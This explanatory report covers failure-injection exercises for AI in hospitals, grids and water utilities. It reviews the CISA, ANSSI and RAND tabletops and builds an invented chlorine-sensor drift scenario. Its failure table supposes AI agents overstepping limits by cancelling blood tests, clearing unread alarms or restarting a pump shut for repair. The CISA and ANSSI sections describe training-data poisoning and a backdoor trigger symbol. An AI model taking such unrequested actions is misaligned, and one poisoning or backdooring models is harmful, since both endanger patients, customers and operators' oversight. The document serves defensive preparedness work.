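# Tabletop and simulation exercises that inject failures into AI-assisted healthcare, energy and water systems

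## What these exercises are and how an AI-assisted system can fail

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people say how they would respond to a scenario as it unfolds, without operating any equipment. In a simulation exercise, people or software act on a mannequin, a simulator, a testbed or a computer model, and the consequences play out. Hospitals, electricity companies and water utilities use both to rehearse emergencies such as floods, cyberattacks and mass casualties. These organisations now also rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to advise their staff, and occasionally to act, so AI can fail during an emergency or cause one. Exercise organisers can make the AI fail by deliberately introducing a fault, such as wrong advice, a false sensor reading or an outage, and then observe the response. This technique is called failure injection.

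These exercises test the whole AI-assisted system, meaning the AI and the staff, equipment, procedures and data around it. The surroundings matter because an accurate model can be used on a ward where nobody would notice if it went wrong, while a mediocre one may do little harm where a nurse or operator checks each output against another source.

### What AI does in the three sectors

Hospitals use AI mostly to estimate risk. A model reads the electronic health record and gives each patient a score, such as the chance of sepsis, and a high score triggers an alert. The federal brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* analyses an American Hospital Association survey in which 71% of US acute care hospitals had predictive AI in their records system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The share was 96% among hospitals with more than 400 beds and 37%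 among independent hospitals. About nine in ten of the hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict how inpatients would fare, and fewer than half used it to recommend treatments. Generative AI, which drafts text, was in the records systems of 31.5% of hospitals that year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Research has concentrated on image reading. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of these, 88 concerned diagnosis, such as finding fractures on X-rays or bleeding on brain scans, and 26 concerned treatment decisions, including changes of dose.

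Operators in a grid control room must keep generation equal to consumption from second to second and keep every line below its limit. Forecasting models estimate demand and wind and solar output from minutes to days ahead. When the expected flows would overload a line, which is called congestion, software can suggest which generators to turn down or which switches to change, but the operator normally decides.

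Water utilities have slower processes and fewer people watching them. Scheduling software chooses when to run pumps so that tanks fill while electricity is cheap and pressure never drops too far. Leak-detection models compare the water entering a district with the amount its customers should be using, which is easiest to do at night. At the treatment works, a model may use measurements of the incoming water to recommend doses of chlorine or of the chemicals that make dirt clump together.

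Grids and water networks run on operational technology, the computers and controllers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), describes where AI is used in these systems. Small predictive models can run on the controllers beside the equipment, and larger ones monitor a whole site for early signs of breakdown. Language models mostly run on the office network and work on exported data, and the agencies advise strongly against letting them make safety decisions.

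### From discussion to live drill

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the common exercise doctrine for American public bodies, divides exercises mainly into those in which people talk and those in which they act in real time. Tabletops are in the first group, as are games, in which teams make moves under set rules and see the results. *Exercise Descriptions*, a page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes a basic tabletop, whose scenario stays fixed, from a more advanced one, in which new messages keep changing the scenario. Only the advanced form suits an exercise about an AI system whose performance worsens over the day.

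Drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises all require people to act. A drill checks one function in one organisation, such as a ward's switch to paper prescribing. A functional exercise puts managers and command staff under realistic time pressure, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. In a full-scale exercise, several agencies send out real crews.

HSEEP classifies exercises by what participants do, but research on AI failures also needs terms for the system they act on. A simulator imitates the workplace, using, for example, a mannequin with a pulse or a replica control room that receives readings from a model of the grid. A testbed contains real controllers, sensors and pumps, usually at reduced scale and cut off from customers. A computer model can leave people out, which allows thousands of runs but omits the part of the system most likely to catch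 a mistake. A live drill happens in the working service, with real patients or customers, which limits the failures organisers can inject. They can switch off a risk alert for an hour if staff have another way to watch the patients, but they cannot send a wrong dose to a real patient's bedside.

In all the staffed formats, the scenario advances through injects, which are scripted events or pieces of information that participants receive at set times. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), who ran 25 exercises for 743 trainees, give emails, alerts and breaking news as examples in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*. Some injects require a decision, while others provide a fact that becomes useful later. A sequence of injects can also cover weeks of events in an afternoon, which allows a discussion to deal with slow deterioration.

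Larger exercises keep their injects in a timed script called the Master Scenario Events List. Controllers release the injects and keep play within bounds. Evaluators take no part in the response and compare what people do with the plans and procedures that should have applied. A short debrief, the "hot wash", follows immediately, and a later after-action report records what the exercise showed and what is to change. When the scenario includes AI, evaluators also need a log of what the AI displayed at each moment and what the right answer was. Without it, they cannot tell whether a team sensibly agreed with the software or followed it into an error.

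### Where failure injection comes from

Failure injection grew out of work on computers that had to keep working when their parts failed. In *The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer*, Avizienis, Gilley and colleagues (1971) described an experimental machine that had been running at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory since 1969. They designed it for unmanned flights to the outer planets lasting ten years or more, with no technician in reach, so it carried unpowered spare units. When its circuits detected a fault, it repeated the last stretch of the program, which corrected temporary faults. If a unit was permanently faulty, the machine replaced it with a spare.

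The whole gain depended on detection and replacement working, so the team also built the machine as a laboratory tool into which they could inject temporary and permanent faults. Engineers use "coverage" to mean the probability that a system catches a failure before it does harm, and a later section deals with estimating it.

In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1993), Arlat, Costes and colleagues argue for injecting faults because real ones are rare and injection makes them occur sooner. Injection also tests a safety mechanism on the faults it exists to handle. A backup that has never been needed remains untested, even after years of trouble-free operation. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer note in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (1997) that the method uses only emulated faults and does not measure how often failures occur. Similarly, an exercise on a hospital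 ward can show what staff do when the AI recommends the wrong drug, but not how often the AI will make that mistake.

Faults can go undetected in AI systems, as they did in an aviation test from the 1980s. Benson, Mulcare and Larsen (1987), in *Hardware Fault Insertion and Instrumentation System*, injected 2,715 faults into an airliner's flight control computer. Comparators, circuits that check parallel outputs against each other, caught 96.3% of the faults while the basic flight program ran and another 1.3% once an autopilot mode was in use. The remaining 2.4% produced no visible disagreement between outputs, so they could have accumulated unnoticed until a rarely used calculation exposed them. A separate self-test designed to search for faults found all of these.

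The STAR computer detected corrupted data by storing each number with extra digits that made the whole a multiple of 15, so any remainder after dividing by 15 meant a fault. Advice from an AI has no such check digits. A wrong dose within the normal range looks like a right one, and catching it usually falls to a person with other work to do.

### The failures to inject

The table lists seven ways the AI part of the system can fail, with an invented example of each for healthcare, energy and water.

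| Failure | Hospital | Grid control room | Water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | The sepsis alert stops when the records system goes down | The wind forecast does not arrive before the evening peak | The leak-detection service loses its connection |
| Plainly wrong | A dose a hundred times the usual one | A forecast of zero demand for a city at dinner time | A schedule that pumps from an empty tank |
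| Plausibly wrong | A scan with a small bleed comes back as normal | Advice to open a line whose loss would overload its neighbour | A chlorine dose slightly too low for warm weather |
| Slow drift | A risk score loses accuracy after the laboratory changes its test method | Forecasts miss by more each month as homes add solar panels | A growing leak gradually becomes the model's idea of normal night use |
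| False data | A loose probe makes a sick patient look stable | A stuck meter makes a full line look half empty | A fouled sensor makes muddy water look clear |
| Tampering | An intruder alters the model so that it ignores one drug interaction | An intruder edits the manual from which an assistant takes its switching steps | An intruder raises the dosing model's upper limit |
| Unrequested action | An AI agent cancels a blood test as a duplicate | An AI agent clears alarms that nobody has read | An AI agent restarts a pump that a crew has shut down for repair |

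The rows overlap, because some name a cause and others name what staff see. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, work through a hypothetical case that spans several of them. A transmission company uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching step that is unsafe but plausible. The operator, tired of alarms and short of time, accepts it because it looks like ordinary procedure. Other tools then reuse the same bad information. Exercise designers who want to inject this failure have to specify both the corrupted source and the advice on the screen, because the operator's response depends on the advice and the repair depends on the cause. Retraining the model, for example, would not correct a manual that an intruder has edited.

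Drift is the easiest failure to leave out of an exercise because no single moment of it makes a good scene. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe it as a loss of accuracy when new data stop resembling the data the model was trained on, and note that a change in the production process can also affect the model. Hospitals seem poorly equipped to notice drift. Although 79% of the users in the American survey did some monitoring after installation, only six of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed proposed continuing checks for it. Unrequested action is possible only where the AI is an agent, meaning software with permission to carry out steps itself, so organisers can skip that row if the AI only gives advice.

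### Silent failures and automation bias

An outage is obvious because the screen is blank or the forecast is missing, so an exercise can open by announcing it. The exercise then tests the fallback, meaning how staff work when the AI is off or no longer trusted. It checks whether the paper forms exist, who remembers the manual calculation, and how much slower the work becomes. Plainly wrong output tests much the same things, because staff quickly notice it and switch to the fallback.

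In a silent failure, the AI keeps running and looks normal while its output is wrong. Plausible errors, drift, false data and tampering can all be silent. Organisers cannot announce the fault, because the exercise tests whether anyone will find it. They have to hide the wrong output among correct ones, give participants ordinary work to do, and leave some independent evidence within reach, such as a patient who looks worse than the AI's score suggests. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly recommend training plant operators to check AI output against vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses. Evaluators time how long the error persists and record what participants do in the meantime. Tabletops test this poorly, because a facilitator who reads out the AI's recommended dose draws attention to it.

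After staff notice a silent failure, someone must have the authority to overrule the AI or switch it off, at which point the failure becomes an outage. A hospital that rehearses only outages practises working without the AI, but not noticing that the AI has failed.

The main reason people fail to notice an AI system's mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or overlook problems it misses, despite contrary evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the software recommended it. In an error of omission, a nurse overlooks a deteriorating patient because no alert sounded. An exercise needs to inject bad advice to test for the first and withhold an alert to test for the second. The missing alert is harder to score because nothing appears on the screen, so the organisers have to decide beforehand when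 a careful person without AI would have noticed the problem.

In studies by Strong and colleagues, some clinicians accepted incorrect recommendations, while others dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error even though the AI was performing as expected. These findings are a reason not to treat distrust as the cure for accepting wrong advice. A team that rejects everything would get full marks in an exercise that rewards only rejecting bad advice, so the script must include good advice too.

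### Robustness and resilience

Robustness and resilience both describe a good result, and people often use them as if they meant the same thing. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing during a disturbance, while resilience is how well and how fast it recovers after a disturbance has degraded it. Suppose a water treatment works loses its dosing advice at noon. If the operators go back to testing small samples in jars and water quality barely changes, the works is robust. If quality falls, but the works shuts its outlet and has clean water flowing again by evening, it is resilient but not very robust.

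A hospital may get through a day on paper without harming anyone, then need a week to type the records back in, during which every risk score is unreliable. An exercise that stops when staff find the fault or switch to paper forms misses this recovery period. To test resilience, the organisers have to continue until the AI is back in use and its data are sound.

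## Tabletop discussions in which the AI is what fails

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, talking through an attack on an AI system. CISA organised the session through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership for planning with private companies, and described the exercise as the federal government's first tabletop with the private sector on AI security incidents. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI took part, as did several firms that specialise in protecting AI models, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice. No hospital, electricity company or water utility appears on CISA's list of participants.

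The agency did not disclose the incident at the time, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), but it has since published the scenario. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, drew attention to the document in *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, so utilities that did not take part can run the discussion themselves.

### The email filter

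The AI that fails in the scenario is an email filter that decides which incoming messages reach staff. The scenario has three modules. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to see how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in stages, where their response plans are weak, and what they and the government would tell each other.

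It begins with the filter's operators retraining the model on newer examples of good and bad mail. This is routine maintenance, so players have nothing to respond to yet. The inject matters later, when they need to know which version of the model was running on which day and what data it was trained on. If the organisation keeps no such record, players will discover this during the discussion.

Staff then receive more phishing messages, which pose as mail from a trusted sender to obtain a password or plant malicious software. Attackers may be sending more of them or the filter may be stopping fewer, and staff complaints would rise either way. Players have to say who would notice the rise, when they would call it an incident, and whether anyone would suspect the filter.

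The search for the cause tests whether security staff and the people who maintain the model work together. Security teams are used to looking for an intruder, a stolen account or a malicious program. But when a model has learned the wrong thing, the code may be intact and the logs may show the filter working as trained.

The cause turns out to be a poisoned dataset. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can, for instance, add fraudulent messages that share some small feature and label them harmless, so the model learns to let messages with that feature through. A patch, the usual repair for faulty software, does not fix this. Players have to consider going back to an earlier version of the model, cleaning the data and retraining, and ask what else was trained on the same data.

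The tampered open model inject extends the problem beyond one organisation. Anyone can download an open model and build on it, so a fault in one can reach companies that have never dealt with each other, and the developer may have no list of them. A company has to decide whether to warn others, including competitors, before it is sure of its facts.

Government players enter only in the third module, so until then the companies have to manage on their own and decide when to make the first call to the government.

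An email filter suited a room full of technology companies, but it leaves out most of what is difficult in a hospital or a control room. While the players argue about the cause, the fictional organisation loses passwords, which is serious, but no patient gets the wrong dose and no power line overloads. An office can also manage for a day with a cruder filter and a warning to staff. It doesn't have to fall back on a manual procedure that somebody last used years ago, or control a physical process while people discuss the problem.

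### The second exercise and the playbook

CISA's series page includes the June scenario but no after-action report, so the public findings come mostly from participants. Clayton Romans, then a senior JCDC official, told Axios that the four-hour exercise, which involved 50 experts, had helped the agency work out whom to contact in the private sector when an AI incident happens, and had helped companies work out whom to contact at the agency. This is useful because a missing telephone number can delay the response to a real incident by a day, and is easy to fix once noticed.

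Lucas, an early supporter of the JCDC's AI work, reflects on the exercise in *Thoughts* and is less sure that contacts are the problem. Lucas finds "information sharing" too broad a term because it covers many kinds of information and many pairs of organisations. A group of the kind CISA was assembling may include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and the Department of Justice has a different mission from the Department of Defense. Companies that have a channel may still stay silent because they expect sharing to do them more harm than good. If Lucas is right, an exercise should make players face that harm, for example by having a player company discover that its warning will reach its largest customer first. Lucas also doubts that AI incidents differ much from others, and expects that sectors such as healthcare can adapt their existing arrangements.

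Scale AI hosted CISA's second exercise later in 2024. This time, the participants included organisations that run critical infrastructure and are adding AI to their operations, and they worked with a draft of the agency's planned playbook. This is a better use of a tabletop than an open discussion because players can try to follow the document and see where they get stuck. CISA's series page does not give the scenario, so it is unclear whether the AI that failed was closer to physical equipment, such as pumps, or to office software, such as email.

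The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* came out in January 2025, slightly after its year-end target. CISA credits about 150 specialists from the two exercises with shaping it. The playbook sets out how JCDC partners can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and explains what CISA may do with that information. It also aims to raise awareness of AI security risks across critical infrastructure. An operator whose dosing software has gone wrong could use the playbook to decide whom to tell, but would rely on the utility's own procedures to keep the water safe in the meantime. The two exercises did not set out to test those procedures.

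Even security specialists still consider the matter unsettled, despite the playbook. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on next. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance, and developing incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness.

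### The French airport scenario

A French exercise came closer to testing an AI that runs something physical. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, held it on 11 February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. According to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, with another 50 people as facilitators and observers. ANSSI has published the whole kit in English, including the facilitators' script, so this is one of the few AI tabletops whose timing outsiders can study.

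In ANSSI's *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, a fictional supplier called NeuralForge sells an open-source office assistant that can summarise and send emails, and a video surveillance system used at an international airport. In the first hour and a half of injects, researchers find a flaw in the assistant, attackers use it to steal data from a trading company, and blackmail and press coverage follow. The surveillance system looks for abandoned parcels, armed people and unusual crowd movements, and is permitted to order an evacuation based on its own analysis.

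The airport first appears in the scenario at 4:00 pm, when it issues a press statement praising its cameras. At 4:15, the surveillance team reports an abnormal number of false alarms, more than it can process. At 4:25, the system orders a general evacuation after detecting armed people on the perimeter, but staff find nobody there. At 4:30, investigators find footage of people waving a strange symbol at the cameras just before the detection. At 4:40, the supplier explains that an attacker had poisoned the training data so that the symbol would trigger a false detection.

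The false-alarm inject is the most useful of these for anyone designing a hospital or grid exercise. At that point the AI has only been inaccurate, and players can sensibly respond by withdrawing its permission to order evacuations and having a person confirm each alarm. They have ten minutes of exercise time before that option disappears. Staff can ignore bad advice after it arrives, but when an AI can act, they have to decide earlier, and a facilitator can measure whether a group does.

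ANSSI published a summary of what participants said, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, but no such measurement. The participants widely agreed that the first step was to isolate the compromised system by cutting its internet connection while leaving it switched on, because turning off the power could destroy evidence. They wanted a crisis plan prepared in advance, with a role for each team. They also pointed out that a supplier cannot always fix a model the way it would fix other software, since customers may have adapted the model and an update can undo that work. As stopgaps, they suggested tighter safety filters around the model or a temporary replacement.

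The eight issues that ANSSI drew from the day include the loss of control when organisations let AI act by itself in critical areas, and the division of responsibility between suppliers and customers when something goes wrong. The participants recommended that organisations identify which critical processes depend on an AI system and write those dependencies into their continuity plans. ANSSI notes that these recommendations summarise the discussion and do not commit the participants or the organisers.

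The advice to leave a machine on but disconnect it is sound for an investigation, but it doesn't cover who should watch the terminal that evening. The script ends with the supplier's explanation, so the players never have to run the airport without the cameras' AI analysis or decide when to trust the cameras again. A utility using the kit would need to write those parts itself.

### Exercises in 2026

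*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In a second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so putting pressure on the first developer no longer solved the problem.

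FlowGPT works properly but helps attackers, so these sessions only partly fit the subject. They test the authorities a hospital or grid operator would turn to during a wave of attacks. Officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding to it. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide whom to help first. The government could judge the model's risks only from what the developer chose to disclose, and acting against that developer meant admitting a failure of its own. Participants thought that specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations would be more useful than broad public warnings.

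"AI Interrupted", a three-hour online tabletop on 2 April 2026, had a wider audience. The Global Resilience Federation, a membership body for sharing security information, hosted it through its Business Resilience Council. According to *AI Interrupted* (2026), a notice from Holland & Knight, the law firm that helped to lead it, participants would test their plans against a disruptive AI-driven scenario and identify where their work depended on AI. Holland & Knight also announced a repeat on 24 June. According to GovEvents' *Operational Resilience Series* (2026), the repeat would also address the oversight of AI agents and the weaknesses that AI failure or misuse could expose.

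The organisers also promised to test "minimum viable service levels", the least that an organisation must keep delivering during a disruption. This is worth testing in a hospital, where the minimum might be the number of patients a ward can safely take when risk scores are unavailable. The announcements do not describe the scenario, and no results are public, so we cannot tell whether any participant could identify its minimum. The Canadian chapter of the Business Continuity Institute announced a similar session for 1 October, in which an approved AI tool exposes sensitive information and disrupts critical services (BCI, 2026). All of these events are smaller than the large sector exercises covered in the next section.

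### An invented example: the chlorine sensor

None of the published scenarios gives an operator an AI adviser that gradually goes wrong. The example below does so for a water treatment plant. The plant, the adviser and all the readings are invented, but the legal limits are real.

Chlorine kills microbes in drinking water, and some must remain when the water leaves the plant to keep it safe in the pipes. US federal rules limit this remaining chlorine, not the dose. The maximum is 4.0 milligrams per litre as an annual average. At plants that treat river or lake water, the level entering the mains must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours, and the plant must tell the state by the end of the next business day whenever it drops below 0.2. The lower limit makes the better exercise because it has a short time limit and a duty to notify the state, whereas a few hours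 of overdosing would barely change an annual average.

The invented plant aims for 1.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre at the outlet. The water uses up 0.8 on the way, so the correct dose is 2.0. An AI adviser reads the outlet sensor and recommends a dose, which the operator accepts or changes, and every night the adviser updates itself from the plant's records. On day 0, the sensor starts to drift, reading another 0.05 too high each day. The adviser keeps the displayed level at 1.2 by recommending slightly less chlorine each day, so the true level after *d* days is 1.2 − 0.05*d*. It reaches the legal minimum of 0.2 on day 20. By then the dose has halved, but the operator's screen has shown 1.2 throughout.

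This fits into a two-hour session with six injects. All chlorine figures are in milligrams per litre, and only the controllers and evaluators see the fourth column.

| Minute and day | What the AI shows | What else the players hear | What is true | What the players must decide | What the evaluator records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 10, day 8 | Level 1.2, steady; advises a dose of 1.6 | A routine shift handover | The level is 0.8 | Whether to accept the dose | Whether anyone asks why the dose has fallen from 2.0 |
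| Minute 25, day 14 | Level 1.2; advises 1.3 | A technician's hand test gave 0.5, and the technician suspects the test kit | The hand test is right | Which reading to believe, and who can order another test | The reading they choose and their reason |
| Minute 45, day 18 | Level 1.2; advises 1.1 | The stores clerk reports that chlorine use is down by almost half, with water output unchanged | The level is 0.3 | Who would receive this report, and what that person would do | Whether anyone links the report to the adviser |
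| Minute 60, day 21 | Level 1.2; advises 0.95 | Two new hand tests give 0.15, and the facilitator confirms that the sensor is faulty | The level has been under the legal minimum for about a day | Who switches the adviser off, what dose to set by hand, and whether to warn customers | The name of the person with authority, and the minutes until a decision |
| Minute 80, day 21 | Nothing; it is off | The adviser's supplier replies that its model worked as designed | The supplier is right, and a neighbouring plant uses the same sensor | Whom to call, and in what order | Which contacts the players can produce, and whether they know the state's deadline |
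| Minute 100, day 24 | Level 1.2 from a new sensor, with operators dosing 2.0 by hand; advises 1.5 | The manager wants the adviser back in use | It has learned from three weeks of false readings, and a dose of 1.5 would leave only 0.7 | What the adviser must get right before anyone relies on it again | The test the players set, and who signs it off |

Good players will act before the script prompts them, so the controller needs a result ready if someone asks for a hand test at minute 10. The controller can use the formula to calculate one for any day. The exercise can then skip ahead to the switch-off scheduled for minute 60, leaving more time for the recovery. The evaluator should record what prompted the request, because asking for a test out of habit shows something different from asking because the exercise is called "AI failure".

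The supplier's reply at minute 80, which draws on the French discussions about divided responsibility, is accurate but does not help the operator. The last inject is included because the adviser appears to work properly once the sensor is replaced, although the false readings are still in its records. A plant that ended the exercise when the sensor was replaced would go back to underdosing within days, even though the new sensor was accurate.

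### Why the discussion cannot test noticing

A tabletop gives good evidence about authority, contacts and plans mainly when it exposes problems with them. If nobody can say in a calm discussion who may switch the adviser off, the night shift will not know either. A tabletop reveals missing contacts and unwritten fallback procedures just as easily, and the organisation can correct these the following week. Good answers are weaker evidence, because a team that describes the right steps may not carry them out under pressure. A later section discusses how well tabletop performance predicts real performance.

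Noticing the failure is different, because players are usually told about it. In the French script, the fictional surveillance team has already recognised that its false alarms are abnormal, and the players start from its report. CISA's players are told that phishing has risen, whereas in a real office the evidence might be scattered complaints that nobody has added up. In the water example, the first three injects don't announce the fault, but the players still receive one short message at a time and have no other work. An operator on shift sees the same flat line among many others while handling other tasks, such as signing for a delivery.

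This is a serious gap for silent failures. Lucas argues that in security work the real gains come from detection. In the water example, an alert operator could have found the fault nearly two weeks before there was a risk of breaching the legal limit. Asking the players whether they would have noticed the fault does not fill the gap, because by then they know about it and nearly everyone will say yes.

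A facilitator can still learn something about detection by asking for documents. They can ask when staff last compared the chlorine sensor with a hand test, where the result is, and who would have seen a difference of 0.4. If the plant has a log with weekly entries and a named reader, it has at least a means of catching the drift. The organisers need a simulation exercise to learn whether the reader would act on a difference.

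## National and sector exercises, and how far AI appears in them

National agencies, industry bodies and military alliances also run much larger exercises with electricity companies, water utilities and hospitals. The organisers pick dangers they consider likely or especially damaging, so their scenarios are fair evidence of what these sectors expect to go wrong. In 2025 and 2026 the scenarios mostly involved a hostile state or a criminal gang breaking into control systems, damaging equipment or cutting off water and power. AI appeared mainly as a tool that makes attackers faster.

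### Attacks on the power grid

GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America, is hosted every two years by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) through its information-sharing centre. GridEx VIII took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, and the American Public Power Association (2025) counted more than 370 participating organisations, 48% more than in 2023. Participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70%, and some gas, water and telecommunications companies also took part. Participants stayed at their own workplaces. According to the SANS Institute, a security training company, a control cell near Washington ran the exercise while participants received a sequence of injects and practised their internal procedures. Executives and officials held a separate tabletop exercise on 20 November.

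The scenario combined a heat wave, an international sporting event and a hostile state that attacked the grid with drones, ballistic weapons and vandalism, according to Developments Today's *War-Gaming the Grid's Worst Day*. NERC released its lessons on 2 March 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026). In one finding, about several drones targeting a switchyard at a nuclear power station, participants said government agencies offered a "variety of guidance" on which laws apply to detecting drones, according to a news story that the blog Prophecy Update (2026) reposted.

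No failing AI system appears in these summaries. A failing forecasting model would have fit the heat wave scenario, since such models tend to do worst in weather they have rarely seen. The summaries leave out many of the injects that utilities received, so some utilities may have had to deal with a bad forecast.

The US Department of Energy runs Liberty Eclipse every year on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. The exercise grew out of a 2018 project by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the first full-scale edition took place in 2022. *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid*, a Homeland Security News Wire article, describes an edition in which utility teams worked in an environment that closely resembled their own systems. Months earlier, a red team (the people who play the attackers) had prepared four kinds of attack, ranging from noisy break-ins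 by unskilled intruders to a stealthy compromise designed to produce particular physical effects. The article reports no attendance figures or findings, and none of the attacks it describes involves an AI failure.

For the 2026 edition of Locked Shields, the exercise NATO's cyber defence centre holds in Tallinn, the SANS Institute supplied a working power generation system. Earlier teams had defended a simulation. Computer Weekly's preview, *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*, said 16 teams would protect close to 70 physical control devices and 100 virtual machines. Mistakes would slow turbines and open breakers. Teams would have to keep the power flowing as well as find the intruders, which brings the task closer to an operator's job. The equipment included controllers, operator displays and engineering workstations, but the preview mentions no AI adviser. James Lyne,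 the SANS Institute's chief executive, discussed AI only as something that speeds up attackers.

About 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 NATO members and five partner countries took part in the seven-day exercise Cyber Coalition 2026. In earlier editions, participants helped an imaginary ally, but in 2026 they defended digital versions of their own countries. According to The Irish Times (2026), the Irish players had to stop attackers from stealing classified data, shutting down the national grid and disrupting satellite signals. They included 18 people from the electricity company ESB and a contingent from the national health service, which criminals had crippled with ransomware in 2021. One of the two Irish teams lost control of its virtual grid for 10 or 15 minutes before regaining it, while the other kept the power on throughout.

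Alan Sewell, a lead planner, told the newspaper, "At the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise." This makes Cyber Coalition the clearest case of the gap, because no AI system can fail in it. The newspaper attributed the decision to security and ethical worries about unleashing AI. Those worries are reasonable for an AI that attacks networks, but planners could still simulate an AI failure without running a model, by having a controller type a false recommendation and put it on an operator's screen.

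### Water, hospitals and a war abroad

WIRED's *What Happens if China Hacks the U.S. Water Supply?* describes an April 2026 exercise in which about 30 insurance executives, in six teams, responded to a simulated hack that disrupted 5,000 US water utilities. That is about one in ten of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems, a total given in Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* (2026). None of the players were water operators. Joshua Corman, a former CISA strategist, ran the exercise. A month later he told Congress, in *Research-Driven Resilience* (2026), that he had spent most of his career trying to reduce dependence on undependable technology.

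The game's scenario began on 1 July 2027 with a restricted government warning that thousands of utilities had lost control of their equipment. The teams had to choose which clients to help first, and at least one chose the largest. By the second day, water mains had burst and 2,000 hospitals had no water. All six teams then put human life first, but none explained how it would choose between towns with hospitals. Corman concluded that the insurance industry could not handle such an attack.

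WIRED's account of the game includes no AI failure, but data centres lost their cooling water and cloud services went down. That would also have cut off any utility or hospital whose AI ran in those data centres. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that infrastructure increasingly needs AI, while AI needs power and water. The insurers had no reason to explore this mutual dependence, but a game with plant operators could.

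RAND's war game Inverted Rook also examines failures that spread between sectors. Its players are national security leaders, emergency managers and private infrastructure operators. In one scenario, China moves against Taiwan, and as US forces deploy, hackers attack American banks, ports and the grid. In the video RAND's *A New Wargame for a New Kind of Crisis* (2026), the researchers Heather Williams and Ian Mitch draw four lessons from the sessions so far:

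- Response systems built for regional disasters would need a new model.
- The federal government should settle in advance when it may act first.
- States may hoard resources if the emergency drags on.
- National leaders trying to look strong may contradict local officials who are urging caution.

Williams and Mitch do not mention AI, and they do not say how many people have played.

Hospitals appear in these exercises either as organisations affected by someone else's failure or as one group of participants among many. In the United States, a separate programme helps them prepare for their own technology outages. The American Hospital Association and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, offer a free self-assessment of how well a hospital could provide care during a cyber-related outage, according to TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative*.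 A later section covers hospitals that switch systems off.

### Ready-made scenarios

Most utilities will never take part in an exercise in Tallinn, so free scenario kits from government agencies may matter more. Private trainers use them too. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, security researcher Brian Donohue recommends CISA's scenarios to people planning their first tabletop. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers 15 scenarios for water utilities, covering natural disasters and man-made incidents. According to EPA's *Develop and Conduct a Water Resilience Tabletop Exercise with Water Utilities*, the agency last updated the set in November 2024, adding a wildfire and a disruption of supplies. Each scenario comes with a manual, discussion questions and slides that utilities can edit, so they could add an AI inject to any scenario.

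CISA's tabletop package for water systems goes into more detail about the plant. In a scenario that spans a month, employees click on a fake training email, valves open and close at random, and a pump switches on and off by itself until it breaks. Ransomware then locks the office computers. After the pump breaks, players must explain what it takes to "go manual", how long they could run that way, and whether they could maintain full pressure and full treatment. A utility that relies on AI for dosing or pump schedules would need the same answers. However, none of the three modules includes AI, and an intruder causes the failures in all of them.

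One inject comes close to a silent failure. On day 28, the control system's indicators suggest that chlorine is approaching an unsafe level, and the fail-safe systems shut down distribution. The level only "appears" to be rising, so the reading could be false, but none of the seven questions that follow is about how staff would check the chlorine by hand. Players are likely to spend their time on the broken pump and on what to tell customers.

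A facilitator could turn the package into an AI exercise with small changes. On day 26, when the valves start moving at random, the commands could come from the utility's own pump-scheduling software after a bad update. CISA asks at that point whether the fault is in the operational technology or is a cyber or office IT problem. Players who consider only those answers would look for an intruder who does not exist while the scheduler kept running.

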